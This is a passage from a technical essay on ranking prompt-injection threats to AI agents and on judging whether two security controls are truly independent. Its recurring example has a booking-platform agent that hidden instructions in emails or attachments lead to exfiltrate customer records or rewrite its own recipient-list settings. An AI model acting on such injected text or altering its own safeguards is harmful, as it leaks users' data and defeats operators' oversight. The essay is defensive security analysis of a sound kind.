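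The matrix rates the theft of customer records from the booking platform as Critical. The attack fits the definition of Very Likely because it needs little skill and works against the default configuration, and at that likelihood the rating is Critical whether the developer considers the leak's severity High or Critical. The wrong update is harder to rate because MAESTRO's likelihood levels all describe attackers, although it lists an agent that posts incorrect accounting entries as an example of High severity.

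A team can also write its scales for one industry. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) scores a healthcare system in which a language model answers medical questions with access to patient records. It defines impact by harm to patients, from 1 (no clinical harm) through 3 (recoverable harm to one patient) to 5 (life-threatening harm or failure of the whole system). Likelihood also runs from 1 to 5 and depends on how much clinical knowledge and technical skill the attack requires. Risk is impact multiplied by likelihood, so the maximum is 25.

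They publish detailed scores for one attacker goal, which is to interfere with medical procedures:

| Risk | Likelihood | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misdiagnosis of a critical illness | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| Corrupted medication advice | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Unauthorised procedures | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| One patient's data affecting another's care | 3 | 3 | 9 |

As in MATRA, likelihood comes from the most plausible attack path. For the top two risks, that path is prompt injection, which gets a 4 because the attacker needs only ordinary access and no medical knowledge. For the unauthorised procedures, the attacker usually has to combine an injection with a weakness in the component that assigns tasks, and attacks on that component rate only 2 or 3. Nagaraja and Bahsi give this risk a 3 as a compromise. MATRA's rule of taking the lowest-rated required step would allow a 2, which would lower the score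 to 8 and put this risk at the bottom of the list. Nagaraja and Bahsi plan to check their ratings with clinicians and security practitioners but had not done so when they published.

### AIVSS: scoring the flaw and the agent around it

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) instead starts with a single technical flaw and assesses how much worse it becomes inside an agent. It builds on the flaw's score under CVSS, the standard 0-to-10 scale for the severity of software vulnerabilities. AIVSS is still under development. Huang's (2026) press release, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates version 0.8 to 19 March 2026, and the security vendor Spektion still described it as current in mid-2026.

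The assessor gives the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of ten factors:

- how freely it acts without a person's approval
- how powerful its tools are
- how far plain-language text drives its actions
- how much information about its surroundings it acts on
- how much its behaviour varies
- how hard its decisions are to trace
- how long it keeps memories
- whether it can change identity or role
- how much it works with other agents
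- whether it can modify itself

Two formulas turn these marks into a score:

Uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (factor total ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS score = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. The first two values are almost equal because many attacks on agents are plain text, which anyone can copy. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or absent controls, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones that the team has tested.

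In one of OWASP's ten worked examples, an attacker gradually shifts the goal of a long-running online assistant until it gives inaccurate results. The attack is difficult and does little damage, so its CVSS score is only 2.1. The assistant gets full marks on six factors, half a mark for autonomy and nothing on the other three, for a total of 6.5. The uplift is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98. With no mitigation, the final score is 7.1, which moves the flaw from Low to High. OWASP concludes that when most of the score comes from the uplift, the team should restrict the agent, for example by shortening its memory or adding human oversight, because repairing the flaw alone would achieve little.

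The result depends on small judgements about the factors. OWASP gives the assistant a full mark for self-modification because the assistant updates its own goal. But OWASP's rubric gives a full mark only to agents that can alter their tools or control flow or can write and run code, and half a mark to those that can change only their own prompts or settings. With half a mark, the total would be 6.0 and the final score 6.7, which is Medium.

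AIVSS also groups more flaws at the top of the ranking. CVSS rates three of the ten examples Critical, three High, three Medium and one Low. After the AIVSS uplift, seven are Critical and three are High. OWASP advises users to treat scores within one band as equivalent, so the seven Critical flaws are tied. The examples all assume weak or absent mitigation, so scores in real deployments should be more spread out. But strong controls can lower a score by at most a third, so a flaw at 10 can't fall below 6.7. OWASP calls this limit provisional and expects to adjust it as organisations report how well their mitigations work.

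A more basic limitation is that AIVSS scores flaws rather than attack scenarios. The theft of customer records doesn't depend on a single flaw, because the agent has permission for every step. A team could still use AIVSS's ten factors as a checklist of what makes an agent risky, and score the scenario itself with MATRA or MAESTRO.

### Evidence for a likelihood rating

All these schemes rely on someone's judgement of how likely an attack is. Evidence from past attacks can support that judgement. MITRE maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems, and in October 2025 it began to label each technique by maturity. According to Schneider, a Feasible technique has worked in research, a Demonstrated one has worked in a red-team exercise (a test in which security staff play the attacker), and a Realized one has appeared in a real incident. The same release added 14 techniques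 aimed at agents, including data theft through an agent's own tools.

Schneider recommends first testing the controls on nodes that match Realized techniques. He also notes that maturity measures evidence, not how much damage a technique does. It also doesn't measure how easily the technique would work against a particular system. A Realized technique may be impossible against an agent without the relevant tool, and a Feasible one may be easy against an agent with no controls. The labels are most useful for breaking ties between scenarios with equal scores, or for questioning a Low rating for something that has already happened to others.

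Test results on the model provide more specific evidence, and Van hamme and colleagues suggest using them to improve their ratings. A team converting these results into ratings has to account for repeated attempts. The first-try success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol in the AgentDojo tests was 0.8%, which seems to justify a Low rating for a single attempt. If each attempt independently had that chance of success, a hundred emails would have a 55% chance of at least one success. The right rating therefore depends on how many attempts the developer would tolerate before blocking the sender.

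### From ranked scenarios to high-priority nodes

These schemes rank scenarios, flaws or threats, but the two-control rule applies to nodes. None of the schemes includes a method for passing a scenario's rank down to the nodes in its tree, so the team has to choose one.

The simplest method is to give every node its scenario's score. This is quick, but it overrates the harder paths, because a scenario's score comes from its easiest one. In the default booking setup, the ordinary Telegram link would get a 9 even though it works only if the developer clicks it.

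Scores are more accurate when each path is scored separately and each node gets the highest score of any path through it. A path that ends in the ordinary link has Moderate likelihood, so the link's node gets a 6. The other exits get a 9, and so does any step the attacker must take on every path. A node that appears in several scenarios gets its highest score from any of them.

A third method ranks nodes higher if attack paths meet there. Schneider recommends that teams first test the controls at these nodes and at single points of failure, because one test covers several paths. Protecting a node where paths meet likewise covers all of those paths. The table applies the second and third methods to the default booking platform, with the database step added to the tree.

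| Node | Highest path score | Customer-records paths through it | Other scored scenarios that use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent runs a database command | 9 | 8 of 8 | Outage (9), wrong update (6) |
| Agent accepts instructions hidden in an attachment | 9 | 4 of 8 | Outage, if the competitor attacks by email |
| Upload by shell command | 9 | 2 of 8 | None |
| Email to an outside address | 9 | 2 of 8 | None |
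| Telegram image link | 9 | 2 of 8 | None |
| Telegram ordinary link | 6 | 2 of 8 | None |

The path scores barely separate the nodes, since five of the six score 9. The numbers of paths and scenarios separate them better and put the database first. However, these counts work better as a tie-breaker than as a score, because the number of paths depends on how many alternatives the analyst has drawn. A node can move up the list merely because someone drew its branch in more detail. The number of scenarios is less sensitive to this.

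When scenarios share a node, teams can also easily count controls that don't back each other up. The database step could have the record limit to guard against theft, a time limit on queries to guard against the outage, and a read-only account to guard against the wrong update. That is one more control than the rule requires, but only one of the three guards against each scenario. Teams should therefore apply the rule to a node within a particular scenario, such as "the agent runs a database command to steal records", and count only the controls that would stop that scenario.

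### Where to set the threshold

The team also has to decide the minimum score for the two-control rule. On MATRA's scale, the realistic choices are 9 and 6. A threshold of 9 covers only scenarios with High impact and High likelihood, which is close to Schneider's advice to concentrate on those that are high on both. On the booking platform, it would include the theft and the outage but not the wrong update. A threshold of 6 would include all three, along with almost any other scenario of at least Moderate likelihood, because eight of the platform's nine scenarios have High impact. The ranking would then exclude very little.

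A team can avoid this all-or-nothing choice by setting two levels, similar to those in MAESTRO. For a Critical risk, MAESTRO requires at least one control that prevents the attack and one that detects it. For a High risk, it requires only one of these, plus a way to recover. Both requirements are weaker than Schneider's, which calls for two controls that could each prevent the step. A team could apply Schneider's rule to Critical risks and MAESTRO's High-risk requirement to High ones. If the team rated the wrong update High, it would then need one good preventive control and a tested backup of the database, which seems proportionate for harm that the developer can undo.

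A team could also set the threshold as a miss rate for the whole path. Schneider gives as examples under 5% for high-impact paths and under 15% for medium-impact ones, and says these are policy choices, not industry norms. A miss rate is closer to what the team cares about than a count of controls, but the team has to measure it.

Whichever threshold a team chooses, it should record each scenario's score before adding controls and use that score to decide which nodes need two. MATRA's likelihood takes existing controls into account, so the theft of customer records falls from 9 to 3 once the developer adds the record limit. If the rule covered only scenarios that currently score 6 or more, this one would no longer qualify, and the developer would not have to add a second control. The current score is still useful for tracking the remaining risk.

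A team can also use MATRA's arithmetic to check whether a backup exists, by removing one control at a time and scoring the scenario again. With only the three exit controls in place, the theft scores 3, but removing any one of them returns the score to 9. With the record limit added and rated as effective, the score stays at 3 whichever single control is removed. This check amounts to the rule of two controls per path from the analysis of cut sets, and a team can run it in a spreadsheet. It assumes that removing one control doesn't affect the others, so it can't detect two controls that the same email would defeat.

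## Where the rankings go wrong

Risk analysts criticised scores like these long before anyone applied them to AI agents. Some objections concern the arithmetic, some concern attackers, who can retry and switch routes, and some concern the people who list the scenarios.

### The smaller risk can score higher

Suppose a team grades likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 on the hypothetical scale below and multiplies the two grades.

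| Grade | Chance in a year | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 5% | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | 5–20% | $1,000–$50,000 |
| 3 | 20–40% | $50,000–$500,000 |
| 4 | 40–70% | $500,000–$5 million |
| 5 | Over 70% | Over $5 million |

A 1% chance of losing $10 million scores 1 × 5 = 5. A 30% chance of losing $10,000 scores 3 × 2 = 6, so the team would deal with the $10,000 loss first. But the expected loss (the chance multiplied by the amount) is $100,000 for the first and $3,000 for the second.

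*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) shows mathematically that matrices can rate smaller risks above larger ones. One cause is that grades give an order but not the size of the differences. Wolters Kluwer criticises a matrix in British aviation guidance for this reason, noting by comparison that 70 degrees is not twice as hot as 35. In the scale above, the boundaries between impact grades rise at least tenfold at each step, while those between likelihood grades rise at most fourfold. Multiplying the grades ignores this difference.

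A review of 30 papers that promoted matrices, summarised by the Society of Petroleum Engineers (SPE), found that reversing the numbering can reverse the rankings. If the team made 1 the worst grade instead of the best, the $10 million loss would score 5 × 1 = 5 and the $10,000 loss would score 3 × 4 = 12. The lowest score would then be the most urgent, so the $10 million loss would come first.

Matrices also give very different risks the same score, which Cox calls range compression. A 90% chance of losing $500 has an expected loss of only $450, but it scores 5 × 1 = 5, the same as the $10 million scenario. *Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4* (2016), a paper on IT security, describes scenarios with equal scores whose risks differ by a factor of almost a thousand. People make this worse by avoiding the ends of the scale. eight2late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis*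 (2009) cites an analysis by Hubbard in which 75% of answers on a five-point scale were 3 or 4. If that held independently for likelihood and impact, 56% of scenarios would score 9, 12 or 16.

Cox found that risk matrices can be "worse than useless" when frequent harms are small and rare harms are large. A simpler matrix can illustrate this. It rates a risk High if its chance is over 50% and its loss is over $500,000, Medium if only one of these is true, and Low if neither is.

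| Scenario | Expected loss | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| 70% chance of losing $50,000 | $35,000 | Medium |
| 40% chance of losing $350,000 | $140,000 | Low |
| 5% chance of losing $700,000 | $35,000 | Medium |

The largest risk gets the lowest rating. Tossing a coin would at least put it above each of the others half the time.

Agents may well fit this pattern, because developers tend to protect the most damaging actions most strongly. In the AgentDojo tests of recent models, injections meant only to produce a wrong result succeeded more often than those meant to cause outright harm.

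The schemes designed for agents have similar faults. In MATRA's matrix, a scenario with High impact and Low likelihood scores 3, below the 4 for one that is Moderate on both. MAESTRO uses a lookup table instead of multiplication, which allows an Unlikely harm of Critical severity to rate High, but a Likely harm of Medium severity gets the same rating.

Julian Talbot (2018) acknowledges many of the limitations of matrices but still values them for prompting discussion, which he says can be more useful than the rating itself. Matrices also bring some consistency and keep a workshop on track. Precise numbers, by contrast, are often invented, because few teams have enough incident data to know whether an attack on their agent has a 1% or a 3% chance of success. An auditor can check a grade against its written definition, whereas a figure like 1.7% may be a guess despite its precision.

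Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, discusses 24 problems and recommends replacing matrices with fully quantitative methods. But rough numbers are enough to correct the ranking in the example above. If the true chance of the $10 million loss were 0.1% instead of 1%, the expected loss would be $10,000, still more than three times the smaller scenario's expected loss.

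A team could keep its grades but have each step up represent a tenfold increase, then add the grades instead of multiplying them. Impact would run from 1 for $1,000 to 5 for $10 million, and likelihood from 1 for 0.01% to 5 for near certainty. The $10 million loss would then score 5 + 3 = 8 and the $10,000 loss 2 + 4 = 6, which is the right order. Because of rounding, the expected losses of two scenarios with the same total could differ by a factor of up to 100. The method is coarse, but an auditor can check it, and scenarios two or more points apart will be in the right order if the estimates fall in the right grades.

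### Attackers can try again

An attack that rarely succeeds on a single try can still be likely to succeed if it is repeated. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At 1% per try, the chance of at least one success in 300 tries is about 95%.

| Success rate per try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 300 tries | 3,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
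| 10% | 65% | Over 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 95% | Over 99% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 26% | 95% |

A second control that independently stops 90% of the attacks the first one misses lowers the success rate per try from 1% to 0.1%. As the table shows, the attacker then needs about 3,000 tries instead of 300 for the same 95% chance of success. This gives the defender more time to notice the attack, but if nobody is watching, it only delays the theft.

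Real attempts are not fully independent. A recipient list that blocks an address once will block it every time, so repeating the same attack achieves nothing. A language model can respond differently to the same text, which makes retries more useful, and attackers who learn from each failure can do better than the formula predicts. Tries are also hard to count. A support desk might notice 300 strange emails from one customer, but a single malicious web page gets 300 tries if agents read it 300 times.

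MAESTRO breaks ties by ranking reliable attacks first, which is the wrong order here. That rule makes sense when each failure sets the attacker back or raises an alarm, but an attacker can resend an email without losing anything.

Fixing one scenario can also make the scores of others wrong. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, argues that a rational attacker will go through whichever part of the agent has no security control. If so, an attacker blocked in one scenario will turn to others, making them more likely. After each fix, the team should therefore rescore every scenario open to that attacker, not just the one it fixed.

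One response is to rank attacks that are easy to repeat by impact alone, which assumes that they will eventually succeed. This works well when a single success does all the damage, as in the theft of a whole customer database, but less well when harm builds up gradually. If an attacker tries 300 times to get a $20 refund and succeeds 1% of the time, the expected loss is $60, so the team should estimate the number of successes as well as the harm from each.

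Ranking by impact alone also leaves many ties, as the booking platform's nearly uniform impact grades show. Developers could reasonably break these ties by how many tries an attacker could make before someone stops them. Blocking a sender after five suspicious emails limits an attack that works 1% of the time to about a 5% chance of success overall, provided the attacker can't easily open new accounts. Likelihood should keep its usual role for accidents and for attacks that are expensive or that an attacker can try only once.

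### Scoring systems disagree

Two established methods can also give the same threat different ratings. In *LLM in the Middle*, Moia, Sanz and colleagues (2025) used both CVSS version 3.1 and the OWASP Risk Rating, which is separate from AIVSS, to score 52 threats to systems built on language models. The OWASP method averages the likelihood and impact scores separately, converts each average to Low, Medium or High, and combines the two in a matrix.

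OWASP and CVSS gave the same label to 29 of the 52 threats. OWASP's label was higher for 17 and lower for 6. The 17 are a majority only of the threats where the methods disagreed, although Moia and colleagues write that OWASP was higher in most cases. OWASP rated six threats Critical, and CVSS rated none Critical.

CVSS and OWASP disagree, for example, about the theft of user data, the central harm in the booking example. CVSS rates it 3.1 (Low) because the researchers judged the attack complex, dependent on an action by the user, and only a minor breach of confidentiality. OWASP rates it High. Much of the difference comes from how hard it would be to trace the attacker, a factor that CVSS lacks and that the researchers scored at the maximum of 9. Without this factor, the average impact would fall from 3.75 to 2 and the OWASP label from High to Medium. A team could therefore put this theft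 near the top or the bottom of its list, depending on the method it chose.

The OWASP results also contain a real case of the problem Cox described. An attack that disables some of a model's capabilities scores 5.75 for both likelihood and impact, which Moia and colleagues multiply to get 33.1. The data theft scores 6.5 for likelihood and 3.75 for impact, which gives 24.4. But High starts at 6, so the data theft gets a High label and the attack with the larger product gets Medium.

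Some of this disagreement is legitimate because the methods consider different factors. The OWASP method considers the attacker's skill and motive, while CVSS considers whether a user has to act and whether the damage spreads to other components. Moia and colleagues describe their scores as references rather than exact measurements, and they left out business impact because it varies between companies. Scores also depend on how the model is deployed. In their later analysis, the CVSS score for impersonating a user is 6.4 when the model runs on an external server and 5.0 when it runs on the user's own device, where an attacker would need physical access. Disagreement between methods can be useful if it leads a team to ask which factor caused it.

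Another complaint is that the scores barely separate threats. In the OWASP and CVSS comparison, nine jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its restrictions) all have a CVSS score of 7.6. Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024) tested this more widely in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*. They applied four scoring systems, including CVSS and the OWASP Risk Rating, to 56 attacks on language models, eight of each of seven types. Three language models scored the attacks, and the researchers reviewed the models' reasoning and averaged the scores. The scores varied little between attacks, and the researchers concluded that many of the scoring factors are unsuited to attacks on language models, especially where the assessor must choose from a few fixed values, as in CVSS.

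This conclusion is stronger than the evidence. Eight jailbreaks with similar consequences ought to get similar scores, and averaging three sets of answers removes some of the variation. The scoring also contains errors. Four jailbreaks have identical answers for every CVSS factor, but one scores 7.1 and the others 7.5, even though identical answers always produce the same score under the CVSS formula.

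Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, accept that CVSS distinguishes poorly between isolated attacks but argue that it can do better on whole attack paths. They give each step in an attack-defence tree a CVSS score for how easy it is to exploit, combine the scores along the path, and base the impact on the attacker's goal. The same prompt injection can score differently depending on whether the attacker can log in as a user or must first intercept someone's connection.

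However, a wider spread of scores is not necessarily more accurate. To test accuracy, researchers would have to compare the rankings with the attacks that later succeeded. In 2008, Cox found little rigorous research of this kind on risk matrices, and neither comparison of scoring systems for language models includes such a test.

### Teams stop looking too soon

Even a perfect formula can't rank scenarios that a team hasn't written down. In *Focus on high priority threats(?)*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, Adam Shostack recalls that people at a National Academies meeting on securing AI repeatedly urged a focus on high-priority threats. He considers this advice worrying and possibly dangerous. Teams may prioritize the threats that come to mind first, stop searching once they have found a few serious ones or enough to use up the budget for fixes, and never return to the rest.

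Shostack proposes separating the question of what can go wrong from that of what to do about it, and ranking threats only at the second stage. He also wants researchers to measure how consistently people rank threats, compared with each other and with their own earlier answers. A security team could do this with little effort by having two people score the same ten scenarios without conferring, and again a month later. If their top three differ, small differences in score mean little.

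Schneider's guide partly answers this objection by putting its discovery phase before the ranking. But only the top scenarios get attack trees, so the team has to guess the likelihood of the others without a tree that might reveal an easy path. Drawing quick trees for a few low-ranked scenarios would show how often these guesses are wrong.

Published research can mislead a team in a similar way, because threats that researchers have studied are easier to think of. Chu sorted 116 papers into a grid of 28 categories, based on the part of the agent system they concern and how long an attack takes to do its damage. Some papers fit several categories, so there were 144 assignments. Only 9 of these (6.3%) fell in the six categories for slow or dormant attacks on coordination between agents, outside components such as tool servers, or governance. An even spread would have put about 31 there.

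Chu goes further and claims that research effort is inversely correlated with severity, but the survey doesn't establish this. Chu measures effort by counting papers, which one person classified, and asserts that the neglected attacks are the most severe without scoring severity. The shortage of papers on these attacks is better supported, since their share stayed below 9% when Chu varied the classifications and removed papers at random.

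A lack of published attacks is weak evidence that a scenario is unlikely. None of the ten agent security benchmarks in Chu's survey tests attacks that begin in one session and do their damage in another. In Chu's hypothetical example, a support agent reads hidden text in a customer's receipt and saves it to memory. Six weeks later, it approves a fraudulent $2,000 refund. A team that relied on benchmark results would have no success rate for this attack and should record its likelihood as unknown instead of Low.

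### A second control earns no credit

The two-control rule requires a backup, but common scoring formulas give a team no reason to add one. MAESTRO calculates effective risk by multiplying the risk level (from 1 for Low to 4 for Critical) by the share of mitigation not yet implemented. If a threat has several mitigations, only the most complete one counts. A single fully implemented control therefore reduces a Critical risk to zero, and a second can't reduce it further. Two half-finished controls get the same score as one half-finished control.

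The table compares this score with the share of attacks that would get through if each control independently missed 10%.

| Fully implemented controls | Effective risk | Effective risk if one control is removed | Attacks that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | – | 100% |
| One | 0 | 4 | 10% |
| Two | 0 | 0 | 1% |

The second control cuts successful attacks by a factor of ten, but the effective risk score is zero with or without it. The second control changes the score only when the team removes a control and recalculates.

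MAESTRO tells teams to rank threats by effective risk, so a Critical threat with one finished control scores 0 and falls below a Low threat with no controls, which scores 1. The team may never add a second control, because the threat that needs it is at the bottom of the list. The formula also counts the first control twice, since MAESTRO's likelihood rating already accounts for existing controls.

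MAESTRO's guide partly guards against this. It calls the formula a starting point, and it still separately requires a detective control on Critical risks. It tells teams to count a control as only half implemented if it covers one route but not another. It also warns that a threat with an effective risk of zero may still carry some risk if the control depends on an assumption that could fail, such as a supplier continuing to maintain software. These instructions are sensible, but the guide recommends effective risk for automated dashboards, where a manager would see the zero without the warning.

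MATRA's arithmetic has a similar gap, and AIVSS has no rating above "strong" for a team that adds another strong control.

A better formula would multiply the expected harm by the share of attacks that get past all the controls. If two controls each miss 10% of attacks, that share is 1% when they fail independently and 10% when they miss the same attacks. The second control could therefore reduce the remaining harm tenfold or not at all, and a team can't tell which from the number of controls or their individual miss rates.

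## What makes two controls independent

Safety rules in the nuclear and chemical industries include tests for whether a second safeguard is independent of the first. These tests also work for AI agents, although engineers wrote them for safeguards that fail by accident.

### The double contingency principle

A criticality accident is an uncontrolled nuclear chain reaction, which can happen in a fuel plant if too much uranium or plutonium collects in one place or in the wrong shape. Under the double contingency principle, designers arrange each process so that such an accident would require at least two unlikely, independent and concurrent changes in conditions. An American industry standard recommends the principle, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires it in the design of new fuel facilities. The NRC's *§ 72.124 Criteria for nuclear criticality safety* sets a similar rule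 for spent fuel, but also covers changes that happen one after the other.

The NRC's *Nuclear Criticality Safety Performance Requirements and Double Contingency Principle* (2005) defines a change as unlikely if engineers expect it rarely or never during the life of the plant. They must support that judgement with objective features of the controls, such as safety margins. Two changes are independent if neither causes the other or makes it more likely. They are not independent if any credible event could cause both. Related actions by the same person, or with the same equipment, usually aren't independent either.

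Two changes are concurrent if the effect of the first lasts until the second occurs, even if that is months later. Plants should therefore find and fix a failure much faster than new failures are likely to arise. Suppose a safeguard works for a year on average before it fails. It is out of action a third of the time if each failure goes unnoticed for six months, but about 0.3% of the time if each is repaired within a day.

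One NRC example involves pumping uranium solution into a tank where a high concentration would be dangerous. Two operators each sample the solution first. Sampling alone is not enough, because it is hard to make the two samples completely independent. The arrangement is acceptable if the laboratory also analyses the samples by two different methods, a supervisor keeps the key to the pump, and a detector in the pipe closes a valve when the concentration is too high.

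Assuming that an event is unlikely doesn't count as a control. The NRC's *NMSS-0021* describes uranium enrichment plants that counted an "unlikely event" as one of the two changes without any control to make it unlikely. A developer makes the same mistake by assuming that customers won't think to hide text in an attachment.

The principle is based on how many conditions must change before an accident can happen, not on how many controls there are. A single control can be enough, such as a thick steel vessel whose shape rules out a chain reaction. The Tokaimura plant in Japan had several controls on its process, but losing one condition, the limit on the amount of uranium, was enough to cause a chain reaction in 1999 that killed two workers.

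Double contingency is therefore closer to a rule of two controls per path than to Schneider's two per node. The NRC prefers controls on two different conditions because two controls on the same condition are hard to make fully independent. For an agent, a limit on which records it can read and a limit on where it can send them are controls on different conditions, while two checks on the same outgoing email are controls on one. Schneider's rule requires two controls on the same condition, so teams should expect some nodes to fail it.

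### Single failures and protection layers

Reactor designers use the single-failure criterion, which requires a safety system to keep working after any one failure. The NRC's general design criteria for water-cooled reactors define a single failure as an event that leaves a component unable to perform its safety function. If one event disables several components, their loss counts as a single failure. For example, if a flooded basement disables two emergency generators, that is one failure, however reliable each generator is.

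Chemical plants use layer of protection analysis (LOPA). Engineers start with an event that could lead to an accident and list the independent protection layers, each able to prevent the accident by itself. According to the British government's Health and Safety Laboratory (HSL, 2016), the analysis produces an expected accident frequency to compare with a target, and its rules guard against layers that fail together. The British report *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* includes guidance on applying LOPA to storage tank overflows.

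Suppose a tank would overflow once in ten years without protection, and each of two protective layers fails one time in ten. If the layers fail independently, the expected frequency is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 a year, or once in a thousand years. But if both rely on the same level gauge and usually fail because it sticks, the second layer adds almost nothing, and the tank overflows about once in a hundred years.

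### When an opponent causes the failures

The NRC lets engineers disregard a long series of unlikely human errors if there is "no reason or motive" for it. An attacker has a motive, so the steps in the theft of customer records can't be disregarded on those grounds. They would be very unlikely to all happen by accident, but an attacker can plan them.

Identical copies of a control also protect less well against attackers than against wear. A plant can rely on a second identical pump because the two seldom wear out on the same day, but two identical filters tend to miss the same email, and an attacker who finds that email can send it at any time.

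Attackers can also wait for a gap. Suppose a filter is down one night in every 30. A malicious email sent on a random night has about a 3% chance of arriving while the filter is down, but an attacker who sends one every night will hit the gap within 30 nights.

A single email will seldom get past two truly independent controls by luck, but an attacker can still find a flaw in the first and then look for one in the second.

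The single-failure criterion counts all failures caused by one event as a single failure, and that rule remains useful. If one email gets past two filters, the team should count one failure.

### A checklist for agents

A team can apply this to agents by asking what two controls have in common. In the table, an LLM judge is a language model used to check whether a proposed action should be allowed, and an enforcement point is a place where a control can stop an action, such as the email tool or the database.

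| Question | How one event could defeat both controls | How to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Do both use the same language model? | Wording that misleads one LLM judge also misleads the other | Replace one judge with a fixed rule |
| Does one credential open both? | A stolen key gives access to the records and to the recipient list | Give each control its own account |
| Do both run on one host? | An attacker who takes over the machine switches off both | Move one to another machine |
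| Does one person administer both? | One mistake or stolen login changes both | Require a second person to approve changes to one of them |
| Do both come from one supplier? | A faulty update or a shared blind spot weakens both | Buy or build one elsewhere |
| Do both judge text that the attacker can write? | The same email persuades both | Base one on facts the attacker can't change, such as who is logged in |
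| Do both act at the same enforcement point? | The agent takes a route that avoids it | Place one further along the path, such as at the network |
| Can the agent alter either? | Injected instructions make the agent change the settings first | Keep the settings where the agent can't write |
| Could either fail without anyone noticing? | The other control stands alone for months | Test both on a schedule and raise an alarm when one stops |

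Few pairs of controls will pass every test. For prompt injection, the most important tests are whether both controls judge the attacker's text and whether the agent can alter either control. An outsider who can only send email can exploit both weaknesses. A shared administrator is less serious in this attack, because the outsider can't log in as the administrator, but it matters a great deal if the threat is a stolen password or a careless change.

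Almost every control handles something the attacker has influenced. A recipient list may check an address the attacker chose, but it only compares the address with the list, so persuasive wording makes no difference. An LLM judge has to interpret what it reads, so the attacker can try to persuade it.

It is easy to overlook that an agent may have enough access to change its own controls. On the booking platform, the agent can by default run shell commands and edit files on the developer's computer. If the recipient list is an ordinary settings file there, an attacker could use injected instructions to get the agent to add an address before it sends the email. Van hamme and colleagues list weakened security settings among the platform's nine impact scenarios and rate the impact High. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to bar agents from changing their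 own privileges or writing to logs. They also say that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval.

To use the checklist, a team can list everything two controls share and check whether the failure of any one item would leave the step unprotected. If so, the controls count as one. This catches the shared failures that the spreadsheet check with MATRA's scores misses.

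### How the documents word the requirement

The documents that recommend layered controls set different minimums, and most say little about independence.

| Source | Minimum | Independence |
|---|---|---|
| Schneider | Two controls that could prevent each high-priority node | Required but not defined |
| MAESTRO, Critical risks | One preventive and one detective control | Not mentioned |
| MAESTRO, High risks | One preventive or detective control, plus a corrective one | Not mentioned |
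| Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Several overlapping layers, with no number | Explicit only for monitoring systems |
| NRC, double contingency | Two unlikely changes before an accident is possible | Required, with tests |

On 1 May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners published what is often called the Five Eyes guidance, after the intelligence alliance of the five countries involved. Its section on defence in depth recommends overlapping layers and separate agents for different functions, with strict limits on what passes between those agents. It also recommends controls wherever information enters or leaves the system, including user input, tool calls, data preparation and the running of the model.

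An organisation could put one control at each of these points and still have no backup anywhere. The word "overlapping" suggests that the agencies want more than this, but they give auditors no number of controls to check for. The agencies may have had less need to set a number because they also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which would leave few high-priority nodes.

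For monitoring, the agencies recommend several independent systems that check the agent's reports against the system's logs. They also suggest redundant agents that check one another's work. If those agents run on the same model and read the same documents, they fail two questions on the checklist.

Read together, MAESTRO's definitions call for three types of control on a Critical risk, although its stated minimum names only two. It defines a preventive control as one that stops an attack, a detective control as one that identifies it, and a corrective control as one that helps the organisation recover. Preventive and corrective controls are for all High and Critical risks, and detective controls are for every level.

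### Detection as the second control

Schneider and MAESTRO disagree about whether detection can be the second control. The answer depends on how quickly the harm happens. Process-safety engineers often describe an active barrier as having three parts, which detect the problem, decide what to do, and act. An alarm covers only the first part, so it can prevent harm only if the decision and the action follow in time.

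Detection usually comes too late to stop the theft of customer records, because the whole attack fits into a single turn. An alert a minute later lets the developer warn the customers, but it can't bring the records back, so a detective control shouldn't count as the second control. The NRC similarly requires plants to rely mainly on preventing criticality, and it expects exceptions to be extraordinarily rare.

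A delay can turn detection into prevention. Suppose a monitor takes two minutes to flag an outgoing email and the developer takes 20 minutes to respond. If the mail server holds every message from the agent for half an hour, the developer has time to cancel it. Most support replies can wait that long. The delay wouldn't help with an upload by shell command, which doesn't pass through the mail server.

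An automatic response can be fast enough without a delay. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) proposes a security design for agents on Kubernetes, a system that runs software across many servers. Part of the design is a monitor that watches the operating system and kills any sandboxed process that tries to open a forbidden credential file.

Detection is more useful when harm develops slowly. In Chu's example, an agent saves hidden instructions to its memory and approves a fraudulent refund six weeks later, which gives the team time to find the instructions. Schneider notes that OWASP's table of controls lists logging as a primary control against poisoned memory, because nobody would otherwise notice it, but only as a supporting control against a hijacked goal.

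Detection also lets the developer block a sender after a failed attempt, though this doesn't help if the first email succeeds. Without detection, nobody learns that one of two preventive controls has stopped working.

MAESTRO pairs prevention with detection, which is reasonable for harm that is slow or easy to undo. For immediate and permanent harm, a team needs two preventive controls, plus a way to find out when either has failed.

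### Auditing the booking platform

The sandbox, the recipient list and the link filter on the booking platform provide coverage without redundancy, since each known way out has a control but no backup. The checklist also reveals problems with the coverage itself.

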